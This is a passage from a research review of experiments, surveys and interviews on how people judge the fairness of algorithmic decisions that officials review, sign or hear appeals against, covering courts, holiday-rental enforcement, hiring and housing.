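In both experiments, a superficial human review made an algorithmic procedure seem about as fair as a human one, or close to it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's low-involvement hybrid did not differ significantly from the human alone, except in school admissions. The experiments disagree on whether a thorough review seems fairer than a superficial one. It did in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, by 0.36 points, or almost a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas Chen and colleagues found participants insensitive to review intensity.

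Chen and colleagues probably had enough participants to detect a difference of that size. If the 4,800 observations in the earlier version came from different people, split evenly among the five arrangements, each arrangement had about 960 people. The margin of error for a difference between two arrangements would then be about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the older experiment.

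The wording is a more likely reason. In the older experiment, "low involvement" means that the official makes no separate analysis in most cases, so a participant who imagines being the applicant has to assume that probably nobody will examine the evidence independently. In the court experiments, a judge who gives a brief review still reviews the case. The older experiment therefore varied how many people get an independent human assessment, while the court experiments varied how much attention each person gets. People can consistently care a lot about whether anybody looked at their case and little about how long the review took.

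The ratings in the older experiment look roughly as if participants weighted an independent analysis by the chance that it would happen. The low-involvement hybrid's rating lies 36 percent of the way from the machine's to the high-involvement hybrid's. It would lie about there if participants took "sometimes" to mean about one case in three and cared only about the chance of an independent analysis. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the official in the low-involvement hybrid also has discretion that the official in the machine version lacks. If people value discretion in itself, the chance of an independent analysis counts for less than this calculation implies.

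The type of decision-maker may also matter. People may assume that a judge who looks briefly at a file has enough experience to see what matters in it, and may be less likely to assume this of a school board. They may also assume that a defendant has already had a hearing. Both assumptions would make a brief judicial review seem more substantial than the description says. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data offer weak support for this, as the difference between high and low involvement was smallest in policing, their closest setting to criminal justice, though it was still 0.28 points.

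Neither explanation settles whether participants who seem insensitive to the reviewer's lack of effort overlooked it or noticed it and didn't mind. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach screened out 363 people who failed a single attention check, but the check came before the vignettes, so it cannot show whether the remaining participants took in the difference between "usually" and "never". A clearer notice could make people more critical if they overlook a brief review, but it won't help if they don't mind one. In that case, any pressure for a proper review has to come from somewhere else, such as the law.

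### Which part of the work the machine does

People may pay more attention to the kind of work a human does than to the amount. In May and June 2021, researchers in Lithuania surveyed 269 people online about judges' use of algorithms, deliberately including lawyers and people who had been in court. The survey divided a judge's work into four stages: finding the relevant information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying it out, for instance by writing the judgment. For each stage, respondents used a five-point scale, from fully manual to fully automatic, to choose the level of automation they thought would best ensure a fair verdict.

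Forty percent of respondents chose the middle level of automation for finding information. Only 17 to 21 percent chose it for analysing, deciding and carrying out the decision, where a low level was the most common answer. Preferred levels did not differ significantly among these three stages, so respondents distinguished only between gathering the material and everything a judge does with it. Legal professionals wanted even less automation than others in carrying out the decision. Perhaps they know from experience how much depends on the way a judgment is written, or have an interest in keeping that work human.

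In the vignettes about police, schools and refugees, a person always gathered the material. The algorithm took over the analysis and, in the machine version, the decision too. If Americans think as these Lithuanians did, the vignettes left humans the stage that people mind automating least. A procedure in which software gathers the evidence and an official analyses it could then seem fairer than the low-involvement hybrid, even if it took the official no more time.

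The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment. It used a convenience sample, recruited through channels including a legal news site, social media groups and personal contacts. Respondents also answered about each stage in turn, which encourages different answers. They said which arrangement would produce the fairest outcome, but did not judge a particular case. Still, their answers show that people can distinguish between uses of an algorithm when someone points out the difference.

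### How little control is enough

Psychologists have found a similar insensitivity to amounts among people who use algorithms themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a standardised mathematics test, meaning the share of students who scored lower. Participants could rely on a statistical model or their own judgment, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

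In the first study, with 288 people, only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. That rose to 76 percent when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 percent when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely but had to accept the rest. People were about as willing to use the model when they could change every forecast slightly as when they had full control over half of them.

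The second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted adjustment (percentiles) | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

Letting participants adjust the forecasts made the model considerably more popular, but the size of the allowed adjustment made no detectable difference. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can remove at most about a ninth of an average error of 17.5, so participants with that limit had close to nominal control. They didn't use all of it. They changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average, while people who could adjust by 10 changed them by 5. Perhaps the limit influenced how large a correction seemed reasonable.

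Inattention is unlikely to explain why participants accepted being able to change so little, because they had to type out a sentence describing the rule that applied to them. In a third study, people who could change the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied with the process as people who could change them freely. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, rather than more control. In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for control is not limited to algorithms.

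Later experiments have confirmed that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its predictions, but not that the size of the permitted adjustment matters little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) gave 280 people a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not. Showing them charts of how the model reached its predictions had no significant effect. Participants choosing whether to use the model had only one limit available, which was generous compared with the model's average error of 80 bicycles, so the experiment cannot show whether a limit of 5 would have worked as well.

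The point at which people can intervene also seems to matter. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports another replication, in which some participants could influence the algorithm's design and others could change its results. Being able to change the results, even slightly, reduced aversion significantly, and much more than influencing the design did. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach similarly doubt that the public will be content with algorithmic systems in government if humans only set the policy goals and take no part in individual decisions.

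Applying the forecasting results to decision subjects requires a further inference, because the forecasters controlled the outcome themselves and had their own bonus at stake. In effect, they were the reviewers. An applicant whose file an official reviews has no control. The applicant may value the official's power to change the result for the same reason the forecasters valued theirs, as a safeguard against an obvious mistake, but may also judge it more strictly because somebody else holds it. In the forecasting results, people reacted strongly to whether a power existed and hardly at all to its size. This pattern carries over best, and Chen and colleagues also found it for the thoroughness of a judge's review.

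### What participants have not been told

These experiments describe review intensity in general words, such as "always" and "sometimes" or "thorough" and "brief". They do not vary figures that an agency could take from its own records, such as the override rate, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the algorithm's output. A low rate can mean that the reviewer does little or that the algorithm is accurate, so it is unclear how people would react to it. They might be alarmed to learn that officials change one decision in 200, or they might take it as proof that the software works. An experiment could test this by telling different groups that reviewers change 0.5, 5 or 20 percent of decisions, with the algorithm's error rate held constant.

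Review time and workload raise a similar question. Participants who are told that a review is "brief" can imagine a length they find acceptable, which they cannot do if they are told "forty seconds per file" or "200 files a day". If participants given such figures are still insensitive to review intensity, people really do not mind superficial review. If they become sensitive to it, the existing results depend partly on vague wording, and an agency that published its review times would lose some of the legitimacy it gets from having reviewers.

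A reviewer's lack of authority is almost as poorly understood. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's machine version comes closest to testing it, with an official who collects the information, runs the algorithm and cannot override it. It received the lowest fairness rating of the four, but that official does no analysis either, so we cannot tell how much of the loss in perceived fairness comes from missing authority and how much from missing effort. Separating the two would take one version in which the official studies every file thoroughly but can only pass on comments, and another in which the official has full authority to change the output but signs everything unread. The researchers note that the human in their hybrids always kept final control, at least in theory, and that even the official in the low-involvement version sometimes analysed a case. Participants therefore did not rate complete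 rubber-stamping.

People's ratings may also depend on when they learn how much the reviewer does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants knew how much the official did before they gave their first rating. Outside experiments, people may accept a decision because an official signed it, then learn from an audit or a news report that the official signed hundreds a day. They might then think worse of the agency than if it had never promised a review. An experiment could test this by collecting ratings before and after participants learn how little the reviewer did, and comparing the second rating with that of a group who knew from the start that the algorithm decided alone.

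## What do people think a human reviewer contributes?

People who read only that an official reviews an algorithm's output have to imagine what the official adds. They mostly imagine someone who catches the algorithm's errors and notices what is unusual about a case. Some also expect the reviewer to listen and show consideration, or hope to change the reviewer's mind. Crootof and colleagues list bearing responsibility among the reviewer's roles, but people subject to the decisions seem to mention this much less than lawyers do.

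People's expectations of a human reviewer are often vague. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, examined submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. The submitters called for human review but rarely asked whether it was fit for that purpose.

### Reasons people give and causes that experiments show

Most of the evidence on these beliefs consists of reasons people give when researchers ask for their views. Even sincere reasons can have little effect on how fair people think a decision is. Yurrita and colleagues conducted both interviews and an experiment on the same kind of decision, so their work can be used to compare the reasons people give with what affects their judgments of fairness.

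In July and August 2023, Yurrita and colleagues held hour-long interviews with 21 people who let out holiday homes, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each read a fictional news item, set where their rental was, about an AI system that helps officials investigate reports of illegal letting. Amsterdam had designed such a system but never used it. The researchers sorted the interviewees' remarks under the three qualities in their model of trust: ability (the skills for the job), benevolence (goodwill towards the person) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). They did not ask about these qualities directly.

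Eight of the 21 owners thought officials could correct the system's errors, and eight thought they could complete its partial picture of a case. Others may have agreed without saying so. But the news item mentioned that the system supported officials, which may have prompted people to think about what officials contribute.

The researchers recruited 223 participants online, who did not need to have let out a home. In the hybrid version, the system flags a property, and a civil servant evaluates the output and decides whether to send the owner a first warning letter. In the automated version, the system's output alone triggers the letter. The researchers also varied the type of model (a probability or a check against fixed conditions) and the data (public registers or footage from doorbell and street cameras). Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity from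 −3 to 3, and then the fairness of the process.

The hybrid scored higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. The researchers had registered their predictions about ability and benevolence in advance, but the integrity result comes from an exploratory analysis.

| Quality | Hybrid against automated | Share of variation explained | Change in fairness per extra point | Effect on fairness through this quality (95% interval) |
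|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | χ² = 72.01, p < 0.001 | 32% | +0.42 | 1.40 (1.07 to 1.77) |
| Benevolence | χ² = 39.80, p < 0.001 | 18% | Not significant | Not reported |
| Integrity | χ² = 53.08, p < 0.001 | 24% | +0.63 | 1.23 (0.94 to 1.51) |

The fourth column comes from a regression that includes all three qualities and explains 71 percent of the variation in fairness ratings. The last column comes from exploratory mediation analyses, one for ability and one for integrity.

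Having an official decide raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points, or about 21 percent of the scale's length, compared with 17 percent in Waldman and Martin's public-sector vignettes. Yurrita and colleagues attribute this partly to the system's purely advisory role. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Participants rated fairness after answering 17 questions about the decision-maker and explaining their answers in writing, so the official's presence or absence was probably on their minds.

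The two mediated effects add up to 2.63 points, more than twice the effect they are supposed to explain, so they must overlap. An extra point of perceived ability goes with 0.80 points of fairness when ability is analyzed alone, but only 0.42 in the regression with all three qualities. For integrity, the figure falls from 1.08 to 0.63. People who thought the hybrid competent also tended to think it principled, and it is unclear from the data which belief mattered more. The analysis also has the same weakness as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's, because the researchers did not vary the beliefs themselves.

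The owners' comments about integrity did not predict the experiment's results well. Twenty of the 21 owners judged integrity by the type of model, typically because they wanted to know which rule they had broken, and nine judged it by where the data came from. In the experiment, neither feature had a significant effect on perceived integrity on its own, whereas the official's presence had a large effect. An exploratory analysis suggests that the model and the data may matter in combination (p = 0.04), but this is weak evidence after so many tests. The owners also had more at stake than the experiment's participants, so the two groups may have cared about different things.

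### Catching errors

There is fairly good evidence, both from what people say and from experiments, that people believe a reviewer catches errors. One owner in the interviews wanted a person to check the system's results because databases can be out of date and a house might have an old licence. Seven of the 21 interviewees called AI imperfect, and four worried about the quality of the data. But 13 praised its capacity to process data, and nine thought it could find patterns that humans cannot. They pictured the machine screening the reports and a person checking the result. Only three wanted to know what people had done when they built the system or defined its training data, although errors can start at those stages too.

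The experiment's strong result for ability fits this belief but does not prove it, because the questions about ability cover both processing data and adapting to changing conditions. Participants could have rated the hybrid higher because they expected fewer mistakes, or because they expected an official to be more flexible. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach provide more specific evidence, finding that expected accuracy partly explains the preference for thorough review.

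But the expectation of fewer errors can't fully explain why people value human review. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) compared reactions to human and algorithmic risk assessments that were equally accurate and equally biased. People still found the algorithm's assessments less fair.

People do not generally assume that humans make fewer mistakes than algorithms. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66 percent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision fully. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. *Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) likewise found consumers surprisingly willing to let algorithms make decisions about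 them, especially if the algorithm had a practical advantage. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, 52.2 percent of people in Bambauer and Risch's survey chose the algorithm. Accuracy, price and speed influenced the choice, and higher stakes made people more likely to choose a human.

Some of the apparent faith in humans may come from how researchers describe the options. In AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), the researcher Schaap criticises studies that offer a choice between an empathetic doctor and a robot that is good at calculation. Participants in such studies learn from the description what each is supposed to be good at. When Schaap's team described humans and computers in the same way, people chose whichever gave them the greatest benefit or the most control.

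People can trust an algorithm more than an official and still want the official to check its decisions. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and an official working alone would be right in 80. The official can still improve the results by correcting some of the system's ten mistakes, as long as she introduces fewer new ones. Whether reviewers actually do this is a separate question.

### Seeing individual circumstances

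Owners who wanted a person to fill in what the system missed often said that officials could understand the "shades" of a case. Six of the 21 thought that an AI system could not consider context or give them a chance to argue. Legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that automated decisions neglect qualitative facts, which are hard to put into numbers, but they also warn that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

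In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues on philosophical grounds that only human judgment can meaningfully serve *individual justice*, the principle that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them. Many arguments for adding human judgment to algorithmic decisions assume this principle.

Suppose a system flags a flat because small flats with a complaint from a neighbour have often turned out to be illegal tourist rentals, but the guests were the owner's cousins. If the city added a question about visiting relatives, the system would compare the owner with other people who gave the same answer, some of whom were lying. More data makes the comparison group smaller and more similar to the owner, but the system still predicts from other people's cases. An official can instead ask whether these guests were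 her cousins.

The lay belief partly matches Binns's argument. An owner who wants a person to fill in what the system missed may only want more facts, which better data could supply. Binns's objection would remain however much data the system had. Some owners came close to making that objection themselves. They told Yurrita and colleagues that generalisation was not an acceptable basis for a decision, and that a system should not rely on what other individuals had done. They wanted to know which rule they had broken. A rule is also general, but an official applies it to what the owner did rather than to what similar owners tended to do.

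The experiment provides little evidence that this objection affects people's ratings. If people disliked generalisation, they should have rated the system that checked fixed conditions higher for integrity than the one that calculated a probability, but on average they did not. The large effect of having an official is consistent with a wish for individual assessment, but also with the other beliefs. To isolate the wish for individual assessment, an experiment would have to compare an official who can look beyond the recorded data with one who can only check the system's work.

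Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about whether comparing cases is itself the problem. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that algorithms used alone are procedurally unjust in societies with structural injustice, because their model of which cases are relevantly similar is not nuanced enough. On this view, a reviewer helps by comparing cases better. Geddes (2022) is closer to Binns, arguing in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that courts' growing use of predictions drawn from whole populations is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

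Even if Binns is right, adding a human does not guarantee individual justice. An experienced official may also judge a case by its resemblance to earlier ones. Where human judgment does serve individual justice, Binns identifies two difficulties. It can be hard to combine with consistency and non-discrimination, since an official who treats every case as unique may treat similar people differently. An organisation may also apply human judgment unevenly. If a system passes only uncertain cases to an official, other people get no individual assessment, even though someone whose case was classified with high confidence may have unusual circumstances.

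### Listening and showing consideration

People say that a human treats them with more consideration than an algorithm does. Five owners mentioned care, commitment or consideration, and three wanted officials to show empathy and politeness. One wanted to speak to someone who "can understand what I'm afraid of". Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people see algorithmic decisions, talked about "the human touch". Some felt that a decision without human involvement devalued the person it was about.

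The experiment on holiday rentals supports part of this belief. Participants rated the benevolence of the hybrid at −0.49 on average and that of the automated system at −1.68, a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Involving an official therefore made the decision-maker seem much less uncaring. But both averages are below the midpoint of zero, so participants on average did not see even the hybrid as benevolent towards the owner.

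Yurrita and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the public sector. An owner cannot choose which municipality enforces the rules, whereas a rejected borrower can try another bank. Participants may also have thought a warning too harsh. A simpler possibility is that the official in the scenario did little that was benevolent. The official had to evaluate the system's output and decide whether to issue a warning, but not talk to the owner.

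Benevolence also had no significant link to perceived fairness once the regression included ability and integrity. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tyler's emphasis on respectful treatment, because Tyler studied people who had dealt with the police or the courts. Participants here only read about a letter and had no treatment to judge, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a considerate reviewer would matter to somebody who talks to one.

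### Being open to persuasion

Some people want a human reviewer because they think they could influence one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, start from the theory that people affected by a decision seek control over the process to improve their chance of a favourable outcome, and that they see a human as easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

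*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's distinction between personal agency, in which people control a situation directly, and proxy agency, in which someone else acts on their behalf. Applicants who believe they can win over a reviewer have at most proxy agency, and only if the reviewer takes their side.

One participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* preferred a human because an applicant who met only some of the criteria could say they were "willing to learn" the rest. Others valued variation between officials, because someone refused by one could try another. They expected algorithms to give the same answer throughout an institution, and perhaps in other institutions too. This consistency is usually considered an advantage of algorithms, but it was a drawback for someone who had just been refused. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study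 of recruitment by Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons (2022), which similarly suggests that people prefer humans because they seem easier to convince.

This belief is plausible and comes up repeatedly, but the evidence that it causes the preference for human review is weaker than the evidence for error-catching. Researchers cannot randomly assign a desire for control, and people who have more of it may differ in other ways, such as how much they distrust software. The experiment on holiday rentals was unlikely to detect this motive. The researchers told the story in the third person so that a personal interest in the outcome would not affect the ratings, which left participants with nobody to persuade and nothing to gain.

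A better test would vary how strong a person's case is. If people want a reviewer to influence the outcome, they should want one most when the rules are against them, and someone who easily meets every criterion might prefer a machine that applies the criteria strictly. If people want a reviewer for accuracy, those with strong cases should want one too, because they have the most to lose from a mistake.

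The wish to persuade also complicates the link between human review and fairness, because a reviewer whom people can persuade is not necessarily impartial. An owner who shows that she renewed her licence gives the official a reason that should change the decision, but one who is charming, fluent or persistent may change it without such a reason. People can value the chance to do either, but only giving a relevant reason makes the decision more accurate. Persuasion without one favours people who argue well or have time to try several officials, and where places are scarce, as in school admissions, someone else loses a place.

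People may therefore prefer a human for their own case without thinking that humans are fairer. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke and colleagues, 2021) discusses a survey in which 54 percent of respondents thought that AI would make fairer decisions, and 33 percent thought that humans would. Several other studies in the review found that people considered human decisions fairer, so the survey does not establish what people generally think. Even so, a rejected applicant who asks for a human reviewer may do so because they hope to win, rather than because they believe the procedure is unfair without one.

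### Being someone to hold responsible

There is little direct evidence that decision subjects want a reviewer so that they can hold someone responsible. Yurrita and colleagues do not report responsibility as a theme in their interviews, but the owners may still have cared about it. The researchers kept only features of the decision-maker that affected the views of at least a third of the owners, and they sorted remarks under ability, benevolence and integrity, none of which obviously covers responsibility. They also asked about the benefits and drawbacks of a planned system, and people may think more about who should answer for a decision after it has harmed them.

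The closest evidence comes from an earlier study, described by Wang and colleagues, in which people judged the fairness of human managers by their authority and that of algorithms by their efficiency and objectivity. People may accept a manager's decision partly because the manager is entitled to make it. Someone entitled to make a decision can usually also answer for it, but the study does not show that people valued managers for that reason. An experiment could test this by keeping the review the same and telling some participants that a named official must personally justify the decision, and others that the agency as a whole will do so.

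### What a signer can do without meeting the person

In many agencies, the reviewer works from a file and never speaks to the person the decision is about. How much the reviewer can contribute then depends on what the file contains and on the reviewer's power to act on it.

| What people expect | What the reviewer needs | Can a signer provide it without a meeting? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Independent information, time, and authority to change the output | Yes, if the error is visible in the file or the signer can check another source |
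| Seeing individual circumstances | Facts that the algorithm did not use, and discretion | Only if the file contains a statement from the person, or the signer can ask for one |
| Listening and showing consideration | Some exchange with the person | Partly, through a letter that responds to what the person wrote |
| Being open to persuasion | A way to receive arguments, and discretion | Only in writing |
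| Bearing responsibility | A known identity and a duty to answer for the decision | Yes, although the signer may have had little control over it |

The owner's example of an old licence shows the limits of checking a file. If the signer checks the same out-of-date database, they will see the same old licence and confirm the mistake. A phone call to the owner or a second database could correct it. For errors of this kind, independent information is more useful than extra time on the same file.

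A written statement can replace some of what a meeting does. The owner with the visiting cousins could explain who they were and attach their train tickets, and a signer who reads this and has discretion can judge her case on its own facts. But writing suits some people better than others, and people who submit a statement can't tell from it whether anybody has understood them. Being able to tell was one of the two reasons participants in Lyons and colleagues' study valued interaction.

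People may credit a reviewer with these qualities even if the reviewer only signs off on the system's output. The civil servant in the holiday-rental experiment worked from the system's output, and participants still rated the hybrid of official and system as more able, more principled and less uncaring than the automated system. They may have assumed that the official would investigate or contact an owner when something seemed odd. An official who only signs would do neither, and the owner who receives the warning letter can't tell whether the official did more than sign.

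## What kind of review do people want when they appeal?

People prefer a human reviewer who reconsiders the whole case, deals with them directly and gives them an answer soon. An official who signs a decision before it goes out may do none of these things, even after reading the file carefully.

An appeal differs from a prior signature mainly in what the decision subject knows and can do. A holiday-home owner who appeals against a warning letter knows about the review because she asked for it, and she can tell the reviewer what is wrong. The reviewer can start from her objection and a licence missing from the database, whereas an official who signs hundreds of letters has to search for unknown errors in files that may mostly be correct. The disadvantage is that the person harmed by a mistake has to notice it and complain.

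*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) points out that European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions as well as a right to human intervention. It is often unclear what people can contest. In Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, the same researchers ask what grounds remain for contesting a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its programmers intended, and whether people should be able to contest the data or the choice to use an algorithm at all.

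### Choosing a review procedure

Lyons and colleagues have run two conjoint experiments on appeals. The first, published as *What's the Appeal?* (2022), concerned rejected borrowers and varied who reviewed the decision, how the borrower could take part and how long the review took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) note in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that the type and speed of the review mattered more than the reviewer's identity. Such a ranking depends partly on the options researchers offer. Duration will matter much more if people choose between one day and six months than if they choose between one day and two.

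In a 2025 study of university admissions, Lyons and colleagues varied the reviewer, the reviewer's independence, the communication with the applicant, the style of review and the cost. People preferred human reviewers who communicate directly and decide afresh, which means assessing the application as if nobody had decided it yet instead of only checking the first decision for errors. A fresh decision matters to an applicant whose essay the algorithm undervalued without breaking any rule, because a check for errors would find none.

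These preferences do not necessarily conflict with the court experiments, in which people did not mind if a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation only briefly. Participants in those experiments each read about one court, whereas people who compare two listed procedures can hardly overlook how the reviewer works. A brief review can also be fresh if the judge forms an independent view of the case, but a nominal signer forms no such view and never speaks to the applicant. The wish for direct communication also fits Lyons and colleagues' finding that people want a reviewer they can influence.

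### How much an appeal counts

In a related hiring experiment, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt measured how much different features of a hiring system affect whether job seekers prefer it. They showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent) and which of four safeguards they offered.

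| Feature | Gain in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| A human looks again after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
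| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

The appeal had a weight of 15.6 points, which means that a system offering one was chosen about 66 percent of the time over a system without one. The same weight would result if 31 percent of job seekers always chose the system with an appeal and the other 69 percent ignored this feature, so it does not show that 66 percent want an appeal. The researchers also warn against treating the weights as exchange rates, so the table does not show how many more wrongful rejections people would accept to get an appeal.

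Having a human make the decision mattered more to job seekers than being able to appeal. The experiment described this person as making the decision, rather than merely signing it off. The researchers suggest that this may explain why human involvement had a large effect here but none in the loan experiment, where a person only supervised the algorithm. Job seekers still valued an appeal when a human made the first decision, so they did not treat human decisions and appeals as substitutes.

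They paid less attention to which applications the human would see. If the AI screens first, no person looks at the applications it rejects, yet this arrangement kept about nine-tenths of the advantage of having a human decide every case. An appeal would be the first time a person read an application that the AI had rejected.

People who want an appeal mainly to correct mistakes should value it more when mistakes are common. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need one at an error rate of 30 percent as at 10 percent. But the weight participants gave the appeal stayed about the same, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points. This suggests that people value an appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows that the employer takes them seriously. Alternatively, participants may have trusted an appeal less when the employer's system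 erred often, since the description did not mention how often a second look corrects a mistake. It may also matter that even the most accurate system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, which left many mistakes to correct.

### What people need in order to contest a decision

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports what the 21 holiday-home owners said about challenging a decision. Each owner saw a fictional letter from the municipality that gave a first warning for illegal letting, mentioned a penalty of up to 21,750 euros and allowed six weeks to object by telephone.

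All the owners first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them an information sheet, modelled on Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, which listed the features that had raised the risk score. For instance, the street code added 3.87, and an entry on whether the report was anonymous added 2.5. The owners, one of whom said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed," found the sheet of little use because it listed nothing they could put right.

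Owners would contest different things depending on the mistake and on their knowledge of AI. An owner with a licence could show it, but an owner who had never let the home would have to prove that no letting had taken place. Some owners began to question the system itself, but only in the second situation. Owners who knew little about AI mostly saw no use for information about how the system worked, while those with experience of fairness in AI wanted to challenge the feature weights and how the system was developed.

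Most owners preferred a human reviewer to an algorithmic one, which they thought could not change the result. They wanted the reviewer to help find a solution, and many also expected expertise in AI. But a few described an appeal as a fight, and many asked for a third party with legal and technical knowledge who had not built the system. Even a friendly reviewer would be employed by the municipality that sent the letter. Owners also thought challenging the system itself was more realistic for a group than for one person, since several similar cases could reveal a pattern of errors.

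The owners agreed that they were not responsible for correcting the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time an appeal would take. One wanted the AI's output to be "contested by the employees before they send you the letter". So these owners did not see a right to appeal as a replacement for a proper review beforehand.

The owners were better equipped to appeal than many decision subjects, since all had at least a bachelor's degree. Even so, a few said they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it.

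### When a human reviewer is not enough

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people with far fewer resources. They interviewed 44 applicants, officials and intermediaries, such as lawyers and case managers, about land deeds near Chennai in India and housing assistance around Boston in the United States. Neither process used algorithms, so the study shows how people fare when humans make and review the decisions. In *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary for their research centre, Harvard CRCS, the team rejects the assumption that human review is enough to make a decision process accountable.

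The applicants near Chennai belonged to the Irula, an Indigenous community in which many people own no land. Officials often asked for bribes before they would acknowledge an application, or claimed never to have received it. Residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. Coordinators from a non-governmental organisation helped by keeping dated copies of applications and having officials sign them at each follow-up meeting. When individual requests failed, the coordinators organised sit-ins.

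Around Boston, applicants had a formal right to appeal to a hearing officer, who considered both sides, but using that right well took skill. One lawyer said that tenants who appeal alone may just apologise and promise that the problem will not happen again. A lawyer would instead show that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that a doctor would review the medication, which gives the hearing officer a reason to expect a change. Another lawyer said that applicants often had a good legal defence without knowing it, and that agencies might not help them unless they used the right terms.

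These hearings offer much of what people chose in the conjoint experiments, including a human reviewer and direct communication, but applicants often needed help to benefit from them. Karusala and colleagues call this help *accompaniment*, a term from global health for open-ended support through a system that is hard to use. They found many of the applicants through lawyers, case managers and the Indian organisation, so people who had managed alone were less likely to take part, and the sample may exaggerate how much accompaniment matters. It may also be missing people who gave up alone, which would have the opposite effect.

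### From wanting an appeal to making one

Stated preferences do not show how many people would appeal. In the hiring experiment, a second look took no time or effort, whereas a real appeal takes both and may fail. The Boston-area housing authorities sent letters inviting applicants to respond before denying them because of a criminal record, but one official said few people replied and wondered whether the letters arrived. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users, in which 245 people had not appealed against a platform's decision. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply.

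The number of appeals matters because a thorough review only helps those who ask for it. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 200 people, 10 percent of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects half of these cases. The appeals then correct 10 mistakes. An official who looked at every file beforehand and caught only one mistake in ten would correct 20. The review people prefer for their own case can therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected than a weaker check of every case.

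These choices also cannot show whether people are satisfied after an appeal, because participants chose a procedure without going through it. Two of the applicants around Boston had been through an appeal. One won with the help of a case manager but never understood why the housing authority had turned her down, and said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody. The other lost her housing voucher. She accepted that she had no legal defence, but thought that with an advocate at the hearing she would at least have kept her dignity.

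Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, came closer to testing the experience of appealing. In their online experiment, people contested unfavourable decisions about social media content through different forms of appeal. None of these forms made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In Martin and Waldman's company surveys, a right to appeal to a review board sometimes raised perceived legitimacy, but participants only read that the right existed. People may value the option of an appeal more than making one, although the two studies also differ in the kind of decision and what they measured.

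## Can reasons or a hearing do what a human reviewer does?

Reasons or a hearing can provide much of the perceived fairness that a human reviewer does. People rate a machine's decision as fairer when it comes with either one, and reasons that address the individual case make it seem almost as fair as a human decision. But neither guarantees that anyone will correct a mistake, and both can be mere formalities, as a reviewer's approval can.

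Experiments on reasons and hearings also help show whether people value having a human decide, or only the attention and explanation they expect from one. If people prefer the human only because they expect a hearing or a reason, the human-AI fairness gap should shrink when a machine following the same procedure provides these too. If the gap stays the same, people value something else about the human.

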